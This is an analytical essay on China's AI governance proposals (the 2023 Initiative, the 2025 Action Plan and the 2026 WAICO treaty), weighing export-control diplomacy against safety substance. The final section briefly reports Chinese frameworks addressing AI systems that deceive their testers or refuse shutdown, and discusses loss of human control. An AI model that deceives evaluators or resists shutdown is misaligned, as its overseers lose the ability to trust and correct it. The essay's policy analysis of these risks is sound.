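# Is China's Global AI Governance Initiative diplomacy or a safety commitment?

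## What has China proposed, and what does it oblige anyone to do?

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a statement of principles on artificial intelligence that China's president, Xi Jinping, announced on 18 October 2023. China has since built on it twice. In July 2025 a conference in Shanghai published the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 states signed a treaty there to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body outside the UN system.

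Observers disagree about the purpose of China's proposals. Critics see them as diplomacy, meant to protest US limits on chip sales and gain influence in the Global South (developing countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America). Some Chinese and Western analysts find real safety content in them. Both groups quote the same few pages, so it helps to know first what those pages contain and what they oblige anyone to do.

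Here, a safety commitment means a promise to take a specified action to reduce harm from AI, stated clearly enough that others can tell whether it was kept. A government's promise to test every AI model above a stated size before release and publish the results would qualify, but a promise to develop AI responsibly would not, because no particular conduct clearly breaks it. Whether a commitment is legally binding is a separate question, since a company can make a precise safety promise that no court would enforce, and states can sign a binding treaty that contains no safety promise.

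The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so the English version of an official text may suggest accident prevention where the drafters meant policing or national defence, or the reverse. In the official English text of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the aim is AI that is "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The same ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) begins almost the same list with "safety", but the Chinese word in both places is *anquan*. The Initiative also makes "ensuring social security" a premise of AI development, which here means roughly the security of society at large rather than pensions. How often "safety" occurs in the English therefore reflects the translators' choices more than Chinese policy.

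In this dispute, "export controls" are the US rules that restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them.

### The Initiative: eleven suggestions

Xi announced the Initiative at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Five days later China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, sent the text to the Secretary-General. In his covering note, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), Zhang transmits the Initiative "for your reference" and requests its circulation as a General Assembly document under five agenda items, which range from information technology for sustainable development to the convention banning biological weapons. Circulation puts a text on record without a vote and does not make it legally binding.

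The Initiative consists of a preamble and eleven recommendations. The recommendations cover, in order, people-centred development; respect for national sovereignty; misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, with a line urging restraint in military AI; equal rights to develop AI; risk-based testing and oversight; privacy; discrimination; ethics rules; decision-making by consensus; the use of AI to govern AI; and a larger voice for developing countries. The fourth, on equal rights, also opposes "unilateral coercive measures", a passage that critics connect with export controls. The fifth, on testing and oversight, contains most of the safety content, including a call for developers to keep AI under human control.

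The Initiative's wording creates no legal obligations. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs introduces the eleven items with "we would like to suggest the following". Ten of them open with "We should" and one with "We must". The meaning of "we" is vague, sometimes covering all countries and sometimes governments together with companies and research institutes. The text contains no dates or thresholds and creates no body to report to.

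The Initiative's closest thing to a safety commitment is its recommendation to "promote the establishment of a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". The idea is sensible, but the recommendation leaves open who would build the system, which models would be tested, and what would happen to a model that failed. If China did nothing about testing for ten years, another government could complain of inaction but could not point to a broken promise. The same is true of every other government, because the Initiative makes the same recommendations to China as to the rest of the world.

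In the last of the Initiative's eleven recommendations, China supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on a new international body to govern AI. WAICO was later set up outside the UN system, although the UN's Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) that Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative.

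### The Action Plan: one point in thirteen

China released the Action Plan on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual gathering of industry and officials in Shanghai, and the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance held alongside it. The plan is longer than the Initiative, more practical in tone, and much more focused on development.

Nine of the 13 points are mainly about building, supplying or using AI. They cover opportunities in general (point 1), innovation (2), industry (3), data centres and other infrastructure (4), open-source software (5), training data (6), energy and water use (7), public services (9) and capacity building (12), meaning the training, infrastructure and technical help that let poorer countries develop, use and govern AI. Another three are about how to organise governance, covering technical standards (8), the UN's role (11) and dialogue among companies,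 researchers and officials (13). Only point 10, "Advancing the governance of AI safety", is devoted to safety. The energy point could be counted as risk reduction instead, but safety would not be the document's main subject under any reasonable sorting.

Other points cover safety more briefly. Point 5 includes technical safety guidelines for open-source communities, and point 8 lists security among the areas that need standards. Under point 12, leading AI countries might build platforms through which states recognise one another's safety assessments. Point 13 encourages companies to cooperate on safety in particular fields. Some of these clauses are more concrete than anything in the Initiative.

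None of them amounts to a commitment, though. All six sentences of point 10 begin with "We need to", followed by verbs such as "explore", "promote" and "advocate". The closest is in point 9, where China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes that safety assessment of AI systems in public services "should be conducted regularly". This identifies an action and a class of systems, with healthcare, education and transport as examples, but not who should do the assessments, how often, or who should receive the results. A hospital authority that checked its diagnostic software once every eight years could claim to be following the plan.

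The Action Plan also creates no legal duties. It is a conference document that calls on "all parties" to act, and it lists no governments that accepted it. States can cite the plan, but they breach no obligation by ignoring it.

### The WAICO Agreement, article by article

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in a speech at the same 2025 conference, though the Action Plan does not mention it. According to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), Xi promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. States signed the Agreement eight months later. Unlike the two earlier documents, it is a treaty and will bind the states that ratify it. The clearest account of their obligations is an August 2026 commentary by Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean.

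Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes. Three are to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way that makes it available to all, to widen international cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment, and to narrow the gap between countries with and without access to AI. The fourth is to address risks collectively while promoting AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

Article 3 turns the purposes into functions and confines them to civilian AI. Military uses, on which the Initiative urged prudence, fall outside WAICO's remit altogether. The six functions are:

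- matching supply and demand for AI among members;
- cooperation on capacity building;
- aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, with the sharing of good practice;
- scientific cooperation and joint open-source work;
- promoting global AI governance and convergence with the UN's own process;
- cooperation with other international organisations.

These are tasks for the organisation and create no obligations between its members. A state could join, attend meetings and change nothing about how its companies build or release AI without obviously breaching any item on the list.

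WAICO has only two organs under Article 5, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Under Article 6, the Council elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but the article does not define the chair's powers. Presumably the Council's rules of procedure will define them. The Council may set up subsidiary bodies, so it could later create a technical safety committee or even an inspectorate if enough members wanted one.

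None of the WAICO articles that Magliveras describes currently sets a safety standard, allows anyone to inspect an AI developer, or makes members report incidents or account for their own conduct. The commentary covers Articles 2, 3, 5 to 7, 9, 10, 15 and 17, including those on WAICO's purposes, functions and both organs, but skips several others. One of those could contain a reporting duty, though it would be odd for an international lawyer to leave that out of an essay about WAICO's potential as a regulator.

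Magliveras is fairly optimistic about that potential. He argues that if WAICO managed to produce binding rules, they could take the form of principles and guidelines and would need no new treaty. The UN would then find it hard to keep WAICO out of its own deliberations. This is possible, but the text gives it little support. Article 3 refers to aligning rules and building "policy consensus", which is what organisations do when their members keep the power to decide. Magliveras cites no article that lets the Council impose a rule on a member that voted against it, and whether it can will probably remain unclear until it tries.

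The text covers funding in more detail than risk. Under Article 9, members pay annual contributions on a scale based on their classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten classes plus one for its least developed members. The Council may also consider members' level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can accept contributions from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. It can also earn revenue from cooperative projects. With the Council's approval, a Chinese cloud company, for example, could help fund a body that matches developing countries with suppliers of AI services.

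Any state can join if the Council approves its application, and Article 10 sets no criteria for membership. Under Article 17, a member can leave with at least one year's written notice, but it must still meet the obligations it already had, including unpaid contributions. For now, the clearest duty the Agreement places on a member is to pay its share of the budget.

### How many votes does a decision take?

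The voting rule determines how easily China, or a small group around it, could steer the organisation. Under Article 7, the Council decides by consensus in plenary session, with at least two-thirds of all members present. If members exhaust every effort and still cannot reach consensus, a draft passes with two-thirds of the members "present and voting".

WAICO has 29 members, so its two-thirds quorum is 20. A draft needs two-thirds of the votes, or at least two in favour for every one against. If all 20 members vote yes or no, it needs 14 votes, because 13 to 7 falls short. Magliveras puts the figure at 13, which is right only if somebody abstains. In the UN General Assembly's rules, "present and voting" covers only members that vote yes or no, so an abstaining state counts towards the quorum but not when the majority is calculated. If WAICO follows that practice, 13 to 6 with one abstention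 is enough. More abstentions would lower the number further, in theory to one vote in favour and none against.

If the Council had only three members, its quorum would be two, so two states could meet without the third and decide whatever they agreed on. This is a more realistic worry than Magliveras's other warning, that a single vote could carry a decision. Because a one-to-one vote fails, that could happen only if the other state present abstained, and a state that didn't object strongly enough to vote no would be unlikely to have blocked consensus.

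| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if the whole quorum votes | Votes needed if one abstains | Votes needed if every member attends and votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 13 | 20 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 16 | 25 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 17 | 26 |

Under the voting rule as Magliveras describes it, China has no veto and no extra votes. At a full meeting of 38 members, 13 votes against would block any proposal, including one from China. Any influence China has over WAICO will have to come from other sources, such as hosting the headquarters or having the most technology to offer.

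### Who has joined, and what exists so far

The number of signatories grew from 29 to 37 within about two weeks. CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), from China's state broadcaster, reports that Dominica signed on 30 July and that Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows standard-setting in China, gives the full list, with 16 states under Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). The larger signatories include Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya and Ethiopia.

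The list does not include the US, the UK, Japan, India or any member of the European Union. India is the only one of the five early BRICS members that did not sign (the others are Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa). Some richer non-Western states with large AI ambitions, such as Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, are also missing. If WAICO ever adopted a safety rule, the rule would not bind the leading American AI companies, and among members it would mainly affect China.

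SESEC repeats a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half the world's territory and population. That looks high for population, since together they have about 3.3 billion people, closer to two-fifths of the world total, and China alone accounts for over 40% of those. SESEC adds that most members have limited technical capabilities, and questions whether the organisation will bring real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards by default.

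Chinese reports call all the signatories founding members, but states must ratify the Agreement to be bound by it. Under Article 15, it enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature voted to ratify on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, then signed a decree accepting the Agreement, and the government published the decree on 18 November. According to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026), the Russian foreign ministry was to notify Beijing. These were the only two approvals publicly reported by early December, which would leave the Agreement one short. Four and a half months is not slow for a treaty. The Council of Europe's September 2024 convention on AI and human rights had no ratifications when Magliveras wrote.

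The order in which states ratify could matter, however. When a third state ratifies, China and Russia will be able to form a quorum by themselves. The first Council will presumably have to adopt rules of procedure and financial regulations and set the scale of contributions. Signatories that ratify a year later will join under arrangements they never voted on, which can be changed only by consensus or with two-thirds of the votes.

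Little in WAICO's plans concerns risk. SESEC lists three work priorities: building capacity, matching supply and demand, and supporting the UN's work on digital development and AI governance. China's foreign ministry had the same emphasis in November. Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, quote its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. Guo also put the number of founding members at 38, without naming the newcomer, and described the organisation as still in preparation. In August, SESEC had described its leadership and governance as unsettled. Until the Agreement enters into force, WAICO has no Council to elect a chair, approve a budget or adopt standards.

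## Why do critics call it diplomacy against US export controls?

The three documents require governments to do very little about AI risk, so critics look for another purpose, and opposing the US chip rules is the obvious candidate. Some cite the Initiative's wording and the dates of the announcements. Others focus less on chips and describe a wider contest, in which China uses governance proposals to sell its technology and spread its ideas about state control. The wording is good evidence for the critics, but the dates are much weaker evidence than they seem.

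### Whose measures does the wording describe?

Critics rely most on two sentences in the Initiative's fourth recommendation. In one, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries from developing AI. In the other, it opposes disrupting the AI supply chain "through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Neither sentence names a country, but both describe practices that closely matched American policy in October 2023.

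The US had imposed its main chip controls under its own law in October 2022, and its rules also apply to foreign companies. Since 2020, any firm that uses US technology to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei has been subject to US export controls, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The "exclusive groups" presumably include Japan and the Netherlands, two major producers of chipmaking equipment that negotiated with Washington to align their controls. "Technological monopolies" is vaguer, but could refer to Nvidia's dominance of the AI chip market.

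American officials had also stated their aim broadly. Three weeks before the 2022 rules, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the US must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as semiconductors, as quoted in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). From Beijing's perspective, that goal is hard to distinguish from obstructing another country's development of AI.

The critics' reading seems fair, because Chinese state media also linked the Initiative to US export controls. On launch day, Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative, offering an open approach* (2023) contrasted the Initiative with an American "blockade" and reported the tighter chip rules that Washington had issued the day before.

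The Action Plan's wording is milder. In point 2, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers", in a sentence about scientific cooperation and policy coordination. The phrase would cover chip controls, but also incompatible standards or expensive patents.

Taken literally, the Initiative would also condemn some of China's own conduct. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, in August 2023, less than three months before Xi's announcement. The Congressional Research Service describes such restrictions as a means of pressure and retaliation against US controls. The drafters either did not consider China's measures coercive or had only other countries' measures in mind.

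Chinese scholars reply that exclusion is itself a governance problem. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that a few countries and companies hold most of the computing power, data, models and influence over standards. In Yao's view, developing countries risk continuing to supply data, buy finished products and follow rules made by others. Yao also argues that export controls and technology alliances narrow these countries' choices further and make cooperation harder.

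This argument has some merit. A health ministry with no computing power or specialists cannot test a diagnostic model before buying it, however good the international testing standard is. Computing power is also concentrated in a few countries. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) cite a UN scientific panel's estimate that the US has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. That leaves about 10% for all other countries, and it places China among the countries with substantial computing power, though far behind the US.

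The argument was also weaker in 2023 than it is now. The 2022 chip rules restricted sales to China, and lifting them would have done little for Kenya or Peru, where money and electricity were the larger obstacles. Washington has since extended its licensing to more third countries. Its latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned customers. It also covers data centres anywhere that supply Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above a threshold equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips.

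China's foreign ministry called that rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and complained that the US was interfering in trade between China and other countries. Indonesia and Brazil have both signed the WAICO Agreement. The clause Xi announced mainly served China's interests at the time, but some other governments may now share the grievance it describes.

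### What can the dates prove?

The argument from timing is that China's proposals follow American moves too closely for chance. These are the main dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | The US restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| 17 October 2023 | The US tightens both sets of rules |
| 18 October 2023 | Xi announces the Initiative |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The UK hosts the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park |
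| December 2024 | The US adds controls on high-bandwidth memory and lists 140 more Chinese entities |
| January 2025 | The US issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips |
| April–May 2025 | The US requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip, then says it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| 23 July 2025 | The US publishes its own AI Action Plan |
| 26 July 2025 | China releases the Action Plan |
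| August 2025 | The US approves H20 sales to China in return for 15% of the proceeds |
| September–November 2025 | The US extends its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, then suspends the change for a year |
| January 2026 | The US eases its licensing policy for H200 sales to China |
| 31 May 2026 | The US confirms that chips for Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence wherever they go |
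| 16 July 2026 | 29 states sign the WAICO Agreement |
| 9 November 2026 | The US extends the suspension of its affiliates rule to 10 January 2027 |
| 19 November 2026 | The US rule on remote access and five third countries takes effect |

The US export rules of 17 October 2023 cannot have prompted the Initiative, even though Xi announced it the next day. He was speaking at a summit that China had been planning for months, and no government drafts and clears eleven recommendations for its president overnight. The 2022 rules could have prompted it, since they had already given Chinese drafters enough reason to object. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* describes the 2023 package as closing loopholes in those earlier rules.

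China may instead have wanted its own text in circulation before Britain hosted the first big meeting on AI safety, at Bletchley, two weeks after Xi's speech. On launch day, Global Times complained about Western countries racing to write the rules for AI, as well as about chips. The date fits a protest against export controls, an attempt to act before the British summit, or the ordinary calendar of the Belt and Road Forum, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

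The timing of China's July 2025 plan is weaker evidence for the critics' view. CADE's *China unveils Global AI Governance Action Plan two days after US strategy* presents the close timing of the two plans as a sign of growing efforts worldwide to shape AI governance (the gap was three days, not two). But China would have needed more than three days to write a 13-point plan, and its annual conference was due anyway. The US was also relaxing its export controls at the time. In May it decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, and in July, according to the Congressional Research Service, it dropped a licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms.

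The wording and dates together give the critics slightly more support. China used its harshest language in October 2023, when controls were tightening, and milder language in July 2025, when they were easing. The WAICO Agreement, signed after another easing, refers only to an open and non-discriminatory environment. We would expect this pattern if the drafters had the controls in mind. But three documents are very few, and the treaty's drafters had another reason to avoid confrontational language, because they were seeking members.

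Dates are a poor guide to whether one government was responding to the other, mainly because the US has changed its chip rules so often. China's legislature voted to ratify the WAICO Agreement on 6 November 2026, and ten days later Washington announced new restrictions that affected two of its signatories. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive, though the dates alone could suggest that the US was retaliating against WAICO.

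Beijing's own behaviour weakens the critics' case more than the timing does. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved applications to sell chips such as the H200 to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that Chinese officials told leading AI companies that same month that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if each company said how many it wanted and why.

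By November, about 600,000 H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). Chinese companies wanted the chips, and the mainland asking price for a server with eight of them had roughly tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan. But Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, and officials wanted companies to run their trained models on Chinese processors.

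China's curbs have left 600,000 American chips in storage, which is evidence against the claim that its proposals are a campaign to get more of them. But China may well resent the US export controls, which still restrict Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the equipment China needs to make its own. Washington has also banned, permitted and taxed the same products, so Beijing has good reason to avoid depending on them. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) expected Beijing to ease a temporary bottleneck in training while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal.

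Beijing's resistance to the chips Nvidia was permitted to sell also reveals little about the Initiative, because it dates from 2025, after the Initiative was launched. For the Action Plan and WAICO, it suggests that China gains from complaining about the controls even when it doesn't particularly want the chips, and the complaint is most likely to sway people in third countries.

### A market for Chinese models

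Those countries are also potential customers. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* in July 2026, calls WAICO "a pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack". A stack is all the layers beneath an AI service, from chips and data centres to models and software. Schaefer thinks China is betting on governments that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules they did not write. Schaefer considers the offer more attractive than most of its kind, but China's earlier technology governance organisations had little success.

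Wong and Fedasiuk's *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026) explains most clearly how a governance proposal might help sell products. Chinese developers already work under detailed domestic rules. One standard calls for them to sample 4,000 items from any body of training data and reject the source if more than 200 of them (5%) contain "illegal and negative" information, which includes politically inconvenient material. If another country adopted a similar rule, Chinese models would already comply. An American company would have to build a separate version for that market, suppress answers the government disliked, or leave.

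Wong and Fedasiuk describe three ways such rules could spread. China can push them through international standards bodies, where it filed 505 proposals in 2025, many of them on AI and the internet. It can write them into regional agreements, such as its plans with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations for an AI safety network. Or it can bundle them with infrastructure, which they consider the most important. A ministry that buys Huawei equipment and takes advice from Chinese consultants may copy Chinese regulations simply because it is convenient.

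This is plausible as a forecast, but the evidence is thin. By Wong and Fedasiuk's figures, Chinese companies have invested in or signed contracts for over $22 billion of digital infrastructure in 106 countries since 2017, so the sales drive began before the Initiative and did not depend on it. Wong and Fedasiuk name no country that has adopted a Chinese-style audit of training data. Their closest examples are announcements of joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and the translation of Chinese standards for use in Southeast Asia. They acknowledge that China's engagement may have been "more performative than substantive", and that large numbers of standards proposals may reflect a preference for quantity.

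They also say that the laboratories, safety assessments and datasets in the Action Plan risk excluding American competitors "by design". The text does not support so strong a claim. Point 8 supports the role of established international standards bodies, in which American companies take part, and the platforms for recognising safety assessments in point 12 could help any exporter whose government joined.

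Chinese scholars do not deny the competition for markets. Yao writes that China and the US both try to turn their domestic evaluation systems and risk categories into international ones, to draw third countries into their own ecosystems. The same report praises Malaysia for building "sovereign" AI, part of which runs on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models. Elsewhere it warns that countries find it hard to leave an ecosystem once they have built on its standards, which could also apply to Malaysia.

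The United States is just as self-interested in its AI policy, and more open about it. The US AI Action Plan promotes exports of the country's "full AI technology stack", including standards, to countries that join "America's AI alliance". In March 2026 the US Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose complete export packages, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* also mentions a plan for "Tech Corps" volunteers to promote American models abroad.

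Washington also has its own group, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. By the end of June 2026, 24 signatories had joined its non-binding declaration. Tanner and colleagues report on a July 2026 discussion among AI policy specialists, some of whom questioned what Pax Silica could offer without a public roadmap. Participants also described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments.

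This does not rule out a commercial motive on China's part, but it does show that such a motive cannot by itself disqualify a governance proposal. Otherwise, no large AI power could make one. A toy manufacturer whose products already pass a lead-paint test has a commercial reason to lobby for making the test compulsory, but the resulting law still protects children from lead. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's forum that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign audiences' safety concerns, especially in markets that matter to the competition.

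The comparison requires a test, and China's documents don't contain one. Motive therefore matters more than it would if they were precise. When an agreement leaves most decisions for later, the interests of the people who will make them are among the few clues to how it will turn out.

### Rules that favour the state

The critics' last argument is about political ideas. Basu (2026) argues in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that Beijing has moved from exporting equipment to reshaping the norms of AI governance, and that the norms it favours strengthen governments at the expense of individual liberties. In Basu's account, selling infrastructure gives China material power, while diplomacy at the UN makes its view of the state's role respectable. WAICO would help by letting members agree on positions before taking them to the UN.

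The Initiative gives this reading some support. Its second recommendation opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". A democracy worried about foreign deepfakes at election time could endorse that wording, as could a government that wanted to stop a foreign chatbot from answering questions about its prisons.

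Critics fear that China will use AI governance to spread its censorship, which already shapes Chinese AI. Wong and Fedasiuk describe a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank that tests models on "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty and historical issues. DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 4 June 1989, and the political slant persists when researchers run copies on their own machines without the basic filters. A country that builds public services on such a model imports some of China's censorship even if it hasn't joined any Chinese governance initiative. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025), in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, warn that China is exporting its governance model and could define the limits of speech.

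It is less certain whether China's diplomacy adds much to this. Basu cites a 2024 UN resolution, sponsored by China, that connected AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. However, the General Assembly adopted it by consensus, so no member, including the US, objected strongly enough to ask for a vote. Basu also concedes that internet censorship has spread mostly for domestic reasons, and that a decade of cyber diplomacy by China and Russia suggests other countries are unlikely to adopt their views wholesale.

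In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had neither explicitly endorsed China's AI diplomacy nor backed the institutions it proposed. That changed eight weeks later, when 29 states signed the WAICO Agreement, and more soon followed. Ten of the first 29 signatories were African, although participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe objected that few were.

But a government can sign WAICO's treaty without endorsing Chinese censorship. The treaty mostly offers practical help with AI, which many governments wanted anyway. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first. The published ranking does not separate rich governments from poor ones, but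 developing countries are a large majority of the UN's members.

China's emphasis on development therefore responds to an existing demand. The same ranking helps explain why a proposal can be popular with governments but disappoint people mainly concerned about risk. It also makes the signatures easier to reconcile with Basu's broader expectation that developing countries will take what is useful from China without adopting its politics. Brazil signed, and according to Yao it also plans to spend 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) over four years on its own AI programme.

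## What safety content do defenders point to?

Defenders read the same clauses as the critics, but they also consider what China has said and done about AI risk since 2023, which helps their case. A Chinese standards committee has written three safety frameworks to carry out the Initiative, and the latest covers AI systems that deceive their testers or refuse to shut down. The frameworks are voluntary, though, and China's binding rules deal mostly with content.

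### What would the clauses require?

| Clause | What carrying it out would take | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by risk level (Initiative) | A scale of risk, tests that place each model on it, and rules for each level | The scale, the models covered, the tester, and the penalty for failing |
| Human control (Initiative) | Ways to interrupt a system, and evidence that it will not evade them | How much evidence is enough, and who judges it |
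| Traceability (Initiative; Action Plan, point 10) | Records that link a system's actions to a model, a provider and a user | How long to keep the records, and who may read them |
| Information sharing (Action Plan, point 10) | A common definition of an incident, and governments willing to report their own | What to report, to whom, and how soon |
| Emergency response (Action Plan, point 10) | Officials on call with the power to shut a service down | What counts as an emergency, and who declares one |
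| Mutual recognition of safety assessments (Action Plan, point 12) | Agreed tests, and a way to check one another's laboratories | Which countries and tests, and what follows a wrong result |

The Action Plan's clauses have no deadlines or thresholds either. The lack of thresholds matters most for testing, because no laboratory could examine every model in depth. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China alone.

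The clause on human control is the most demanding as written. In the Initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs tells "R&D entities" to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", which nobody yet knows how to guarantee for highly capable systems. A developer that took the clause literally would have to stop work once it could no longer show that people could switch off its model, but there is no sign that the drafters meant this.

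After an accident, investigators could use traceability records to find the model and the instruction that caused it, but police could use the same records to find out who had asked a chatbot about a banned subject.

The clearest picture of how information sharing and emergency response might work comes from a discussion at the 2026 World AI Conference. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal for a common list of incident types, a standard reporting format and thresholds for deciding which incidents need attention first. This is more specific than anything in the Action Plan. The precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which helped the American and Soviet navies avoid collisions even though they did not trust each other.

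Mutual recognition would let a health ministry with no AI specialists rely on another country's tests of a diagnostic model. The ministry would also inherit any mistakes in those tests, so somebody would have to inspect the laboratories. Progress on this looks slow. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a new official group on AI safety standards, was still proposing to explore such arrangements in March 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety work in China and reports on it.)

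### What did Xi add in July 2026?

On 17 July 2026, the day after the WAICO signing, Xi gave the conference's keynote speech for the first time. In the speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He also said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", meaning AI systems acting in ways people can no longer direct or stop.

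Xi's promises to developing countries were much more precise. He said that within five years China would provide 5,000 training places, set up AI cooperation centres with six regional groups and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system. Anyone will be able to check in 2031 whether it has done so. The safety passages contain no numbers, dates or named institutions, so none of the speech's commitments is a safety commitment. Directly after the sentence on human control, Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a familiar Chinese complaint about US technology restrictions.

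The conference also issued a Chair's Statement, which a host can publish without the participants' signatures. The full version in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) has 15 points. Four of them (7 to 10) are mainly about risk, compared with one of the 13 in the Action Plan. Point 8 calls for leading AI companies to give their models "necessary guardrails" and warns of threats to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. Under point 9, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) must have defined limits on what they may decide, and ways to trace their behaviour and raise alerts. Point 10 calls for emergency mechanisms "on a global scale", but only in connection with terrorists and criminals.

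In *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, an article for Xinhua, Yao (2026) sees a move from general principles towards "more concrete objects and stages". The Statement does identify more clearly than the Initiative which systems worry China, but a company still could not tell from it which guardrails are necessary.

### Does "control" include alignment?

Specialists disagree about what Xi meant. In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu sees "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". Lu writes that Chinese leaders used to put safety at the end of their remarks or mention it dutifully, whereas Xi emphasized "inherent and secondary" risks and early warning. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic and whether action will follow.

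Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, agrees that the speech contains something new, Xi's first known reference to loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) as a risk specific to AI. But "controllable" has been a stock word in Chinese AI policy for years, and it can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati finds it unclear whether China's leaders are worried about alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The phrase "inherent risks" is one hint that Xi might be worried about it.

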